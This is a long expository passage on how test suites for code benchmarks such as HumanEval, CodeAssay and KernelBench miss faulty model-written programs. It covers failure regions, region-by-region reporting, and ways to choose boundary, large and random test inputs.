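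*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) instead measures the share of known wrong solutions that pass every test. Across 257 problems, the average share fell from 8.27% with the original tests to 2.11% after the researchers added generated ones. The number of problems where more than 5% of the wrong solutions passed fell from 81 to 27. The share could not rise for any problem, because a program that fails one test still fails after more are added.

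Extra tests can also reject correct solutions. On 134 of the 257 problems, the stricter generated tests lowered the pass rate of solutions that the researchers had verified as correct. Some of these tests had uncovered a real bug, but others were invalid or required solutions to run too fast. When adding tests lowers a score, part of the drop may come from new false rejects, in which case the old score was less inflated than it seems.

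### An audit that changed grades in both directions

Researchers looked for both kinds of error in the Python benchmark CodeAssay. Its tasks cover ten areas of software engineering, from text processing to databases. The reference solutions average about 20 lines, longer than MBPP's but still short.

Siddeeq and colleagues wrote the tasks in two batches. A team member who had written none of them audited each one, looking for inputs that would break the reference solution, behavior that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and wrong programs that would pass the tests. The detailed record covers the first 138 candidate tasks.

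| Defect | Tasks out of 138 |
|---|---|
| Weak tests (the auditor found a wrong solution that passed) | 59 |
| Tests require behavior that the description does not state | 28 |
| Reference solution fails or contradicts its own tests | 7 |
| Redundant with another task | 6 |
| Security flaw in the reference solution | 5 |
| Ill-posed task or faulty concurrency | 3 |

Of the 138 tasks, 87 had at least one defect, and some had several. The 59 weak suites, 43% of the total, had gaps that the auditor found by deliberately writing programs to get past the tests. A model may never write such a program, so the figure doesn't mean that 43% of passing programs were wrong. Whether the gaps affect scores depends on what models actually write.

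The researchers dropped three tasks and repaired the rest. In the 135 that remained from the first batch, the number of checks rose from 814 to 1,242. They then graded the same 1,890 stored programs with the old and the new suites. Each of seven models had written one program per task under each of two prompts. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), of which 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

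About 5% of the programs that passed the old suites failed the new ones, and about half of those that failed the old suites passed the new ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score only moved from 91.0% to 91.2% and didn't reveal the problems with the old tests.

#### Why the gap between models doubled

Under the standard prompt, the difference between the best and the worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points. A short calculation shows how this can happen while the average stays put. As before, p is the share of correct programs and q the probability that a wrong program passes. If r is the probability that a correct program fails, then

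measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − r − q).

If q and r are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − q, so both kinds of error shrink the gap. However, they have opposite effects on the average and can cancel.

If the new verdicts are right, about 1,724 of the programs are correct and the other 166 are wrong. The old suites failed 87 of the correct programs, so r is about 5%, and passed 83 of the wrong ones, so q is about 50%. The factor is 1 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.45, so a true gap of 23.7 points should have appeared as about 10.7 points. That is close to the 11.9 points the old suites showed.

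Weak tests can widen the gap between models as well as narrow it, because the share of wrong programs that pass can vary between models. On HumanEval, that share was far higher for GPT-4 than for CodeGen-16B, so the small suite overstated GPT-4's score by more. GPT-4 led by 55.5 points on HumanEval and by 49.4 on the larger HumanEval+ suite.

The regrading is an imperfect test of the old suites because the models wrote their programs after the audit, from the repaired descriptions. Where the team had changed a description to settle an ambiguity, a program that follows the new wording may fail an old test that was consistent with the original wording. This probably explains some of the 87 programs that went from fail to pass. The 83 that went from pass to fail are better evidence of weak tests, though a few of them may also reflect a changed task.

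#### The models' results

On all 185 tasks, the final scores under the standard prompt were 77.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 87.0% for GPT-4o, 91.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 98.9% for both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model could revise its program once if it failed the public tests, and these revisions added at most 3.8 points. A second prompt that stressed security did not significantly change correctness.

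The top two models each failed two tasks, and they did not differ significantly from each other or from the two Claude 4.5 models. Of the 21 pairs of models, 12 differed significantly. With so few failures at the top, a handful of wrong verdicts could change the order. The gap between the best and worst models was 9.5 points on data processing and statistics, but 40 points on testing and code quality.

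### What about a single test?

HumanEval had almost ten tests per task, the raw CodeContests about twelve, and the old CodeAssay suites about six checks. These regradings all compare a few tests with many, so they probably understate how misleading a single test would be.

These studies also changed more than the number of tests. Liu and colleagues corrected faulty reference solutions, Li and colleagues removed problems, and Siddeeq and colleagues rewrote descriptions. Most importantly, the new tests were usually better chosen as well as more numerous. Two results suggest that the choice of tests accounts for much of the effect. When Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per task, picked largely because they had caught other models' mistakes, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to the 76.2% it had scored with 764 tests per task. Ma and colleagues compared LiveCodeBench's tests with their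 own on the 101 AtCoder problems, using 40 of each. LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.9% of the wrong programs, while theirs caught 93.4%.

To isolate the effect of the number of tests, a study has to vary that number while keeping the programs and the source of the tests the same. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with model-written solutions to 232 difficult contest problems. Every model, including strong reasoning models of the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower as the study used more of the official tests.

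Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, measured the share of wrong programs caught by test sets of different sizes, starting with a single test. They collected 500 Codeforces problems, each with 200 wrong submissions written by people. Two expert contestants wrote tests for 20 of the problems, and 19 language models wrote tests for all 500.

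| Who wrote the tests | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 80.0% |

One expert-written test missed 44% of the wrong programs, while twenty such tests missed 3%. The choice of tests also mattered, since five expert-written tests caught more wrong programs than twenty written by GPT-4.1.

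A single contest test can also check many more inputs than one call to a function. Li and colleagues show a typical Codeforces problem, about typing with a backspace key, in which one input file may contain up to 100,000 separate pairs of strings. One input to an ordinary function may therefore catch fewer faults than the first column suggests.

The experts' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a small suite would inflate a model's score, assuming that the model's mistakes are as easy to catch as the contestants' and that the tests never fail a correct program.

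| True share of correct programs | Score with 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

A single test would overstate the weaker model's score by 22 points and the stronger one's by 4. In both cases most of the error disappears by the fifth test.

The row for the stronger model is probably too favorable. In the HumanEval comparison, 51% of GPT-4's wrong programs passed a suite of about ten tests, whereas only 6.5% of the contestants' wrong programs passed the experts' ten tests. At GPT-4's rate, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 95% with ten tests.

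## How does a function's correctness change across its input range?

An incorrect function usually fails on only part of its input domain. When the failing inputs lie close together, testing researchers call them a *failure region*. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) describes such a region by its size, measured by the failure rate, and its pattern, meaning its shape and orientation. Both stay fixed during testing, but the tester doesn't know them in advance.

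### Points, strips and blocks

The patterns are usually called point, strip and block, names that come from Chan and colleagues. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) summarizes their work. (Adaptive random testing spreads random inputs evenly over the domain.) The table gives an example of each pattern for a function of two whole numbers x and y, both between 0 and 99, so there are 10,000 possible inputs.

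| Pattern | Where the failing inputs lie | Example | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Scattered over the domain, singly or in tiny groups | Wrong when x and y both end in 0 | 100 |
| Strip | In a long, narrow band | Wrong when x + y is exactly 99 | 100 |
| Block | In one or a few compact areas | Wrong when x and y are both between 40 and 49 | 100 |

When a function fails only on a narrow strip of inputs, the cause is often a mistaken comparison. If a shop delivers free when two purchases, x and y, cost at least 99 together, a program that checks `x + y > 99` instead of `x + y >= 99` is wrong along the line where the total is 99 and right everywhere else.

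The three faults each have a 1% failure rate, so purely random testing finds them equally easily. A hundred random inputs miss any one of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The pattern of failures matters when the tester chooses inputs by a rule. Suppose the tester tries every pair of values from 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, which also makes 100 inputs. One of them, (45, 45), falls in the block. None falls on the points, because no value ends in 0, or on the strip, because every total is a multiple of 10. A tester who reads the delivery rule and tries a total of exactly 99 finds the strip with one input.

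Chan and colleagues thought strips and blocks were probably more common than points. This is plausible because a program usually sends neighboring inputs through the same branch, so a fault in that branch affects all of them. The categories are loose, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) counts a circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip.

Researchers often compare testing methods on simulated faults. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) explains that they choose a failure rate and a pattern, then place a matching failure region at random in an artificial input domain. Random placement removes a clue that testers of real code have. In the delivery example, the strip of failing inputs lies along a limit stated in the task description.

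### Size, precision and combinations of arguments

A tester can sort lists and strings by properties such as length, even though they lack obvious axes like x and y. Candidate C in the odd-elements example reads only positions 0, 2 and 4, so its failure region begins at seven elements. If the list contains positive integers, each equally likely to be odd or even, C's failure rate rises with length as follows.

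| Length of the list | Failure rate of candidate C |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0% |
| 7 or 8 | 50% |
| 9 or 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 99% |

All three examples in the task description are lists of four or five elements, and C is always right on lists of those lengths. Testing it on more such lists would not reveal the fault, whatever numbers they contained.

Numeric precision can divide the domain in a similar way. A function that computes the longest side of a right triangle as √(a² + b²) returns 50 for sides of 30 and 40. For sides of 300 and 400, it correctly returns 500 in 32-bit arithmetic but returns infinity in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest finite 16-bit number is 65,504, so 300², which is 90,000, is too large to represent, even though 500 would fit.

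Other faults need a combination of arguments. A Python function that returns the last k elements of a list might be written like this:

```python
def last_elements(lst, k):
    return lst[-k:]
```

A function that returns the last k elements of a list with `lst[-k:]` works for every k from 1 up to the length of the list. But when k is 0, `lst[-0:]` means the same as `lst[0:]`, so the function returns the whole list instead of an empty one. If the list is empty, this output is still correct. A suite that tests k = 0 only on an empty list will therefore miss the fault, even if all its other tests use non-empty lists.

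### A date checker that rejects the 31st

Task 124 in HumanEval asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. Liu and colleagues found that the benchmark's own reference solution was wrong, and they print the two lines responsible. One of them makes the function return False under this condition:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The other has the same form, but it lists the seven longer months and ends in `day > 31`.

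Python groups `and` before `or`, much as arithmetic multiplies before it adds. The condition above therefore means

(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30.

The list of months applies only to the part in parentheses, so the function returns False for any day after the 30th, whatever the month. The parentheses should be around `day < 1 or day > 30`. The line for the longer months has the same mistake, but it does no harm there because no month has more than 31 days.

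We can now map what the two lines do to every date in an ordinary year.

| Months | Valid dates up to the 30th | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| January, March, May, July, August, October, December | 210, none rejected | 7 valid dates, all rejected |
| April, June, September, November | 120, none rejected | 4 invalid dates, all rejected |
| February | 28, none rejected | 1 invalid date, rejected |

The two lines reject 7 of the 365 valid dates, or 1.9%. If we draw the months across a page and the days down it, the failing dates all lie in the bottom row, which makes them a strip. (A February check in the same form, ending in `day > 29`, would also reject every 30th and add 11 more dates.)

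A test on the 15th of one month would pass, and so would twelve tests on the 15th of every month. Ten valid dates chosen at random would miss the fault 82% of the time. A tester who remembers to try day 31 would find the fault with December 31 but miss it with April 31, because April 31 is invalid and False is the correct answer.

None of HumanEval's original tests for this task exposed the error. Liu and colleagues found it when their generator produced the input 12-31-1999. People wrote HumanEval's reference solutions, so the error also shows that human-written code, like code from language models, can be wrong on just a small part of its input range.

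### GPU kernels tested at one shape

An input to a GPU kernel has a shape as well as values. A kernel may handle one shape correctly, such as a table of 64 rows and 256 columns, and another incorrectly, such as a table of 64 rows and 3 columns. KernelBench's five random inputs for a task all have the same shape.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested 24 small numerical routines, 15 correct and 9 with a planted fault. Some were real GPU kernels and others were stand-ins that ran on an ordinary processor. Sarkar ran each routine on inputs of varied shapes and compared the outputs with a reference computed in 64-bit precision. This test rejected all nine faulty routines and passed all 15 correct ones, whereas a conventional check at one shape had passed all nine faulty routines. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty routine, repeated the experiment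 on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on each.

#### How the softmax fault works

One of the faulty kernels computes softmax on each row of a table by replacing each number x with eˣ and dividing by the row's total. It reads each row into a block with a fixed number of places. If a row has three numbers and the block has four places, the kernel has to fill the leftover place with a value that doesn't affect the total. That value should be −∞, because e to the power of −∞ is 0. The faulty kernel uses 0 instead, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the total.

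For the row (0, 0, 0), the correct total is 3 and each share is 1/3. The faulty kernel computes a total of 4 and returns 1/4 for each share. A row of 256 numbers fills a block of 256 places with none left over, so the kernel gives the right answer.

Sarkar's results follow this division.

| Row lengths tested | Failures | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (powers of two, such as 256) | 0 | 10 |
| Boundary (such as 3) | 6 | 10 |
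| A mixture of both | 13 | 30 |

The zero in the first row occurs because the kernel never uses the wrong filler when the row fills the block. A thousand more tests at those lengths would also pass.

The values in the row matter too, which probably explains some of the passes at boundary lengths. For the row (10, 10, 10), each number adds about 22,026 to the total, so the extra 1 hardly changes it. The faulty kernel returns 0.333328 instead of 0.333333, a difference that many tolerances would allow. A test can find this fault only if the row leaves part of the block empty and its numbers aren't too large.

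The mixture's 43% failure rate depends on how many inputs of each length Sarkar included. It would have been lower with a larger share of regular lengths, and about 60% with none. The first two rows of the table are therefore more informative about the kernel than the third.

In a companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) found an even sharper contrast for a second faulty softmax routine, which failed all eight cases at boundary lengths and none at regular lengths. Precision made less difference, since testing only in 32-bit arithmetic and testing only in 16-bit arithmetic each exposed the planted faults in 59 of 80 runs.

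#### Faults that are wrong almost everywhere

Most of the planted faults did not depend on shape in this way. One kernel left out a factor of one half when computing GELU, so its outputs were twice the correct size. Another multiplied negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Two others omitted a square root. Each of these four kernels failed 29 or 30 of its 30 cases. According to Sarkar, the conventional check had passed them because its tolerance was larger than the errors it measured.

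The two groups need different changes to the test. Adding shapes exposes the softmax fault, which a stricter tolerance at row length 256 would miss. A stricter tolerance at the existing shape is enough to expose the GELU fault.

At least one fault belongs partly to both of these groups, although Sarkar says that the faults divide cleanly between them. Attention, a step in which a language model weighs pieces of text against each other, divides its scores by √D, where D is the length of the lists of numbers that it compares. One faulty kernel leaves out this division. Sarkar places it among the faults that appear at essentially every shape, yet the study's results record failures only for D of 8 or more. Shape matters here because omitting the division has no effect when D is 1 but makes the scores eight times too large when D is 64.

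Sarkar planted the faults, so the study doesn't measure how often any model writes faulty kernels. The faults are realistic because they imitate mistakes that earlier papers had documented in model-written kernels. All nine faulty kernels passed the conventional check, but we can't infer from this what share of faults such checks miss in practice.

### An audit of model-written kernels

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that KernelBench overstates the share of correct AI-written kernels by 31 percentage points.

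To get this estimate, the researchers sampled three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level. They asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to look for flaws in each kernel and write a test for each one it suspected. They checked the tests by hand, removed the mistaken ones, and ran the rest on all the kernels that a separate team, Lange and colleagues, had produced with an automated system.

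A drop of 31 points means that at least 31% of the previously passing kernels failed the new tests, because no more than 100% could have passed originally. Biberstein and colleagues, who considered all possible input values, found errors in only 8.6% of the passing kernels they examined. The two groups studied different kernels, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The audit also took a broader view of what a kernel should handle, and criticized KernelBench for changing only the values in an array and never its shape or memory layout.

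A failure at another shape is an error only if that shape is in the function's intended input domain. Suppose a task shows the model an array with 1,024 columns and never mentions other sizes. A kernel that works only for 1,024 columns is arguably correct, and many programmers write such kernels to gain speed. If the task is to replace a general-purpose library function, the same kernel is wrong. The audit gives only a total for the failures, so we can't tell how far the 31 points would shrink under the narrower reading of the input domain.

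The estimate may also be too low, because the tests target flaws that o3-mini suspected in a small sample of kernels, and other kernels may contain flaws that nobody looked for. A pass on KernelBench shows that a kernel is correct on typical values at one shape, but a large share of passing kernels fail when the conditions change.

### Does the function generalize, or does the model?

All the examples so far concern one function and its inputs. A separate question is whether a model that solves one version of a task can also solve slightly different versions. Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023), in *Turbulence*, built a benchmark to find out. Each of its 60 question templates contains one or more blanks, which the benchmark fills with different numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even integers in a list from one position to another. With the positions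 1 and 8, a correct answer is

```python
def sum_even_ints_inclusive(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1:9] if x % 2 == 0)
```

The slice `lst[1:9]` stops just before position 9, so position 8 is the last one included.

The function takes only a list as input, and the task fixes the positions 1 and 8. If the benchmark asks the question with 100 different pairs of positions, the model writes 100 functions, each with its own input domain and possibly its own failure region. If a programmer instead asked for a single function that takes the list and both positions as arguments, the 100 pairs would be part of that function's input domain.

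Good results on one question don't guarantee good results on the other. A model might write a perfect function for positions 1 and 8 and a wrong one for positions 100 and 200. It might also solve every version of a task with functions that all fail on an empty list.

#### What the benchmark found

*The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, a later and larger study by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, tested 22 models on 100 versions of each template. Each model answered every question five times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, for a total of 1.32 million answers. A function counted as correct only if it passed a fixed set of tests and matched a reference solution on random inputs.

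The table sorts the templates by how the model did across all 100 versions. It covers two of the stronger models, at temperature 0 and at each model's default setting.

| Result on a template | GPT-4o, 0 | GPT-4o, default | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer correct | 26 | 13 | 27 | 18 |
| Every version solved at least once, but not always | 10 | 26 | 3 | 11 |
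| Some versions solved, at least one never solved | 21 | 19 | 27 | 29 |
| No correct answer to any version | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No model got every answer right on all 60 templates. GPT-4o got at least 95% of answers right on a typical template, but at temperature 0 it was fully reliable on fewer than half of the templates. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are an outdated measure of what models can do.

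The third row is the most interesting, because it suggests that the particular numbers in a question affect whether the model can solve it. Honarvar and colleagues call this "inconsistent generalisation". But a template can fall in this row by chance. Suppose a model answers any version correctly half the time, whatever the numbers. It fails all five attempts at a given version with probability 1/32. Across 100 versions, it should fail about three completely, and there is a 96% chance that it fails at least one. If it answers correctly 80% of the time, that chance drops to 3%. The row is therefore better evidence on templates where the model usually succeeds. At temperature 0, the five attempts are often nearly identical, so five failures may be little more evidence than one.

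Honarvar and colleagues illustrate the third row with a template about counting the submatrices, or rectangular parts, of a table that contain a given number of integers. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was right in all five attempts when the number was 107 and wrong in all five when it was 111. By the same calculation, a model that succeeds half the time would get about three versions right in all five attempts and about three others wrong in all five, so this pair alone doesn't show that 111 was harder for the model than 107.

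One of the wrong functions for 111 also has its own failure region. It counts only the nonzero entries in each part of the table, when it should count all of them, so it is correct on tables without zeros. If the suite had contained only such tables, the function would have passed, and the researchers would have concluded that the model could solve this version. A benchmark that compares neighboring tasks therefore still needs tests that cover each function's input domain.

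### Reporting results by region

An overall pass or failure rate hides most of the differences described above. A tester can preserve them by dividing the input domain into regions, testing each one separately and reporting the results side by side. The overall failure rate for any particular use is then a weighted average:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₘθₘ,

where θᵢ is the failure rate in region i and wᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in that region.

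The date checker shows why this is useful. The table compares two uses of the checker, counting only the faults in the two printed lines. One use covers every date in an ordinary year equally often, and the other covers only the last day of each month, as a payroll program might.

| Region | Failure rate | Share of all dates | Share of month-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 28 | 0% | 336/365 | 1/12 |
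| Days 29 and 30 | 0% | 22/365 | 4/12 |
| Day 31 | 100% | 7/365 | 7/12 |
| Overall | | 1.9% | 58% |

Both columns describe the same function with the same regional failure rates, and only the weights differ. A reader can work out the failure rate for a third use from the regional rates, but not from the 1.9% alone.

Each regional figure should come with the number of tests it is based on. If a tester draws ten random inputs from a region and none fails, the failure rate there could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. We can be more confident about the softmax kernel at regular lengths, but only because we know how the fault works.

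A benchmark that grades many functions should report how many pass the tests in every region of the input range, as well as how many pass in each region. Suppose ten functions all pass the tests on ordinary inputs, six pass those on empty inputs and seven pass those on very large inputs. Anywhere from three to six functions could pass all the tests, depending on how many fail on both empty and very large inputs. Under the strict rule, only the functions that pass in every region count as correct.

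The tester should choose the input regions from the task description before looking at the results. A tester who chooses them afterwards can isolate each failure in a tiny region and make the rest of the table look perfect. If new failures suggest a better division, the tester can check it with fresh inputs.

Reports should label input regions without tests as untested. Similarly, Honarvar and colleagues state that their results apply only to the parameter values they sampled, which for whole numbers had at most three digits. A kernel benchmark that uses one shape can report the share of kernels correct at that shape and list other shapes as untested.

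## Which inputs should a test suite contain?

A test suite should contain inputs from every part of the input domain where a function could plausibly go wrong. Testers don't know in advance where a particular function's failure region lies, but the task description usually suggests where to look. They can work in this order:

1. Write down the input domain and its preconditions.
2. Divide the domain into classes of inputs that a correct function should handle in the same way.
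3. Take a typical member of each class, and its boundary values.
4. Combine the classes of different arguments.
5. Add inputs of the largest permitted size.
6. Add random inputs.
7. Add inputs that break known wrong solutions.

A person can do the first four steps by hand. The others usually need a program that generates the inputs and a reference solution that computes the expected outputs.

### The input domain and its preconditions

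HumanEval's common-elements task is a good one to practice on, because ChatGPT's faulty function passed all of its original tests. The function receives two lists and must return the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The description doesn't limit what the lists may contain, but Python can't sort a mixture of numbers and text, so a tester has to exclude some inputs. Here we take the domain to be all pairs of integer lists, including empty lists and lists with repeats.

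Writing preconditions as code lets a program discard invalid inputs automatically. Liu and colleagues did this by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, using assertions such as `assert n > 0`.

Invalid inputs cause false rejects, since a correct function may crash or return anything when an input breaks the problem's rules. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates tests for programming-contest problems. Zhou and colleagues checked four earlier collections of generated tests against the contest sites' official verdicts. The collections rejected 26% to 46% of the correct submissions and accepted 8% to 12% of the wrong ones. They often traced the false rejects to invalid inputs.

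Their system guards against this with a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. A language model writes three candidate validators and 40 trial inputs, 10 valid and 30 that narrowly break a rule. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. With this and other changes, the share of correct submissions that failed fell to 14%.

### Classes and boundary values

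Dividing the domain into classes is called equivalence partitioning. If a correct function should treat all members of a class alike, one or two members may be enough to represent it. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) point out in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* that this method may overlook edge cases within a class, so testers add boundary values.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a program that branches on whether a number `a` satisfies `a > 0 && a <= 60` (where `&&` means "and"). In a faulty version, the second comparison is `a < 60`, so the two versions differ only when `a` is 60. A typical value such as 30 misses the fault, and an integer drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Testing the values on both sides of each edge (0, 1, 60 and 61) finds it in four tests.

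Sizes have boundaries too. For a list, these include having no elements, having one element, and the largest length that the task allows.

Sometimes a boundary depends on several arguments together. Guo and colleagues give the example a + b ≤ 5. If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 100, the four combinations of their extreme values add to 0, 100, 100 and 200, none of which is near the boundary. The tester needs pairs such as (2, 3), which adds to 5, and (3, 3), which adds to 6.

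### Combining arguments

A function with several arguments may handle each one correctly in most cases but fail on a particular combination of values. For example, `last_elements` fails when k is 0 and the list is not empty.

One systematic approach, category-partition testing, starts with a list of input properties and a few choices for each. The common-elements task has at least four properties: the length of the first list, the length of the second, how many elements they share, and the signs of the shared numbers. With three choices for each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The tester can cross out the impossible ones, such as an empty list that shares elements with the other list.

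The number of combinations grows quickly as properties are added. Ten properties with three choices each give 59,049. A common compromise is to include every pair of choices at least once instead of every full combination. For four properties with three choices each, nine inputs can do this if no combination is impossible. Any nine such inputs would include the pair of conditions that breaks `last_elements`, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular choices are combined.

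### A suite for the common-elements task

A function with the same fault as ChatGPT's could look like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, which can lose the order.

The table builds a suite class by class and shows what this function returns in the standard version of Python.

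| Class | Input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list is empty | [4, 3, 2, 8], [] | [] | [] |
| Nothing shared | [1, 2], [3, 4] | [] | [] |
| One shared element | [5, 1], [9, 5] | [5] | [5] |
| Repeated elements | [2, 2, 3], [3, 2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| Several shared elements | [4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| Shared numbers include a negative one | [0, −1], [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [0, −1] |
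| Shared numbers include one above 7 | [6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first and fifth inputs come from HumanEval's original tests, and the last is the one Liu and colleagues' generator produced. Only the last two expose the fault.

The reason is the way Python stores sets. A small set has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. Python puts a non-negative integer in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8, if that slot is free, and reads the slots in order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out sorted. The number 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. In every original input that Liu and colleagues print, 8 is in the first list but not the second, so it is never a shared element.

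The boundary between 7 and 8 is not in the task description, and a tester who knew nothing about Python's sets would have no reason to test it. But negative numbers are an obvious input to try, and they expose the same fault.

Longer lists don't necessarily help. If both lists contain the numbers from 0 to 99, the function returns them in the right order, because Python gives larger sets more slots. The tester has to vary the values as well as the lengths.

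A tester can also find the fault by trying every small input, which is one of the strategies in Zhou and colleagues' system. There are 13 lists of up to two elements chosen from −1, 0 and 1, which make 169 pairs of lists, and eight of these pairs expose the fault. If the tester chose the elements from 0, 1 and 2 instead, the function would be right on all 169 pairs.

### Inputs large enough to expose slow code

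If speed is part of the task, the suite needs inputs that make a slow solution exceed the time limit. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) presents tests for 26,600 contest problems and describes several cases where small inputs were not enough.

One problem is to compute the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B multiplied each pair separately, which takes 10 multiplications for a list of five numbers but about 20 billion for the longest permitted list. A fast solution squares the sum of the numbers, subtracts the sum of their squares and halves the result. The difference in speed is too small to detect in small tests but shows up with a long random list.

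In another problem, the tester needs an input that is both large and specially arranged to show that a program is too slow. The input is a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights. Starting from any square, a player may keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the largest possible number of moves. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a program that simulates the walk from every starting square. With random heights, the average walk ends after about 0.7 moves, so the program finishes quickly even on a long row. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program simulates about 5 billion moves for 100,000 squares.

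Language models rarely write inputs like these directly. He et al. examined tests from AceCoder, a method in which a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. One problem asks for the most expensive meal that combines a main dish with a side dish, when some pairs are not allowed. There may be up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, but none of AceCoder's 16 tests had more than five. A program that tried every pair passed because it never had to check more than 25 pairs, but at the upper limit it would have to check 10 billion.

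He et al. think the model kept to small cases because it had to be confident of the answers. AceCoder also discards tests that a stronger model's solution fails, and long tests are more likely to contain mistakes and be discarded.

#### Programs that write the inputs

He and colleagues' solution, called HardTests, is to have the model write programs that generate inputs. A program of a few lines can produce a list of 200,000 numbers that a model could hardly write out itself. HardTests obtains inputs in four ways:

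- The model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the description.
- The model writes a program that returns a random input within the permitted ranges, and HardTests runs it 20 times.
- If the answer falls into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes one such program for each category, and HardTests runs each of them ten times. Otherwise nearly all random inputs might have the same answer.
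- The model describes several flawed solutions, such as trying every possibility, and thinks of situations in which they would fail or run too slowly. It writes a program to generate inputs for each situation, and HardTests runs each of these ten times.

A validator then removes the invalid inputs. Problems end up with 39 tests on average.

He and colleagues measured what each kind of input contributed by grading programs with only some of the tests and comparing the results with official verdicts. The table shows the share of passing programs that were correct, averaged over four difficulty levels.

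| Tests used | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs written directly | 42% | 81% |
| The same, plus random inputs from generator programs | 65% | 91% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79% | 93% |

The added tests rejected very few correct programs. The share of GPT-4o's correct programs that passed fell only from 97.7% to 96.5%.

Each row uses more tests than the one above, so some of the improvement may come from the number of tests. But timing probably explains much of it, since about 30% of the wrong programs from the study's three models failed because they exceeded the time limit.

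Large inputs can reveal faults even when speed isn't part of the task. For example, a Python function that calls itself once for each element of a list will normally crash on a list of 2,000 elements, because Python limits such nested calls to about 1,000 by default.

### Random inputs

Random inputs can expose faults that nobody thought to look for, but only if the generator produces inputs that trigger them. Suppose a tester fills two lists with ten numbers each, drawn at random from 1 to 1,000,000. The lists will share an element in only about 1 test in 10,000. In the rest, the correct answer is an empty list, so thousands of tests would fall in the same "nothing shared" class.

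A better generator first draws a few numbers to put in both lists, then adds other numbers to each. If the lists share three random numbers from a wide range, the faulty function returns them in the right order about one time in six, so a single test has roughly an 83% chance of exposing the fault.

#### Changing existing inputs, as EvalPlus does

Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus, the method behind HumanEval+, avoids the need for a separate generator for each task. It works in four steps:

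1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to produce difficult or interesting ones. Three different prompts yield about 30 valid inputs per task, called seeds.
2. EvalPlus picks a seed at random and makes a small change that suits its type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, and removes, repeats or replaces part of a string. In a list, it can remove or repeat an element, or insert a changed copy of one.
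3. If the new input meets the preconditions, it joins the pool and EvalPlus can change it again. This continues until there are 1,000 new inputs or an hour has passed.
4. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the generated function on every input and compares the outputs.

ChatGPT and the automatic changes complement each other. ChatGPT can write inputs that satisfy complicated conditions, such as being a palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions). A general-purpose random generator would almost never produce such inputs. But asking ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, whereas the automatic changes cost almost nothing.

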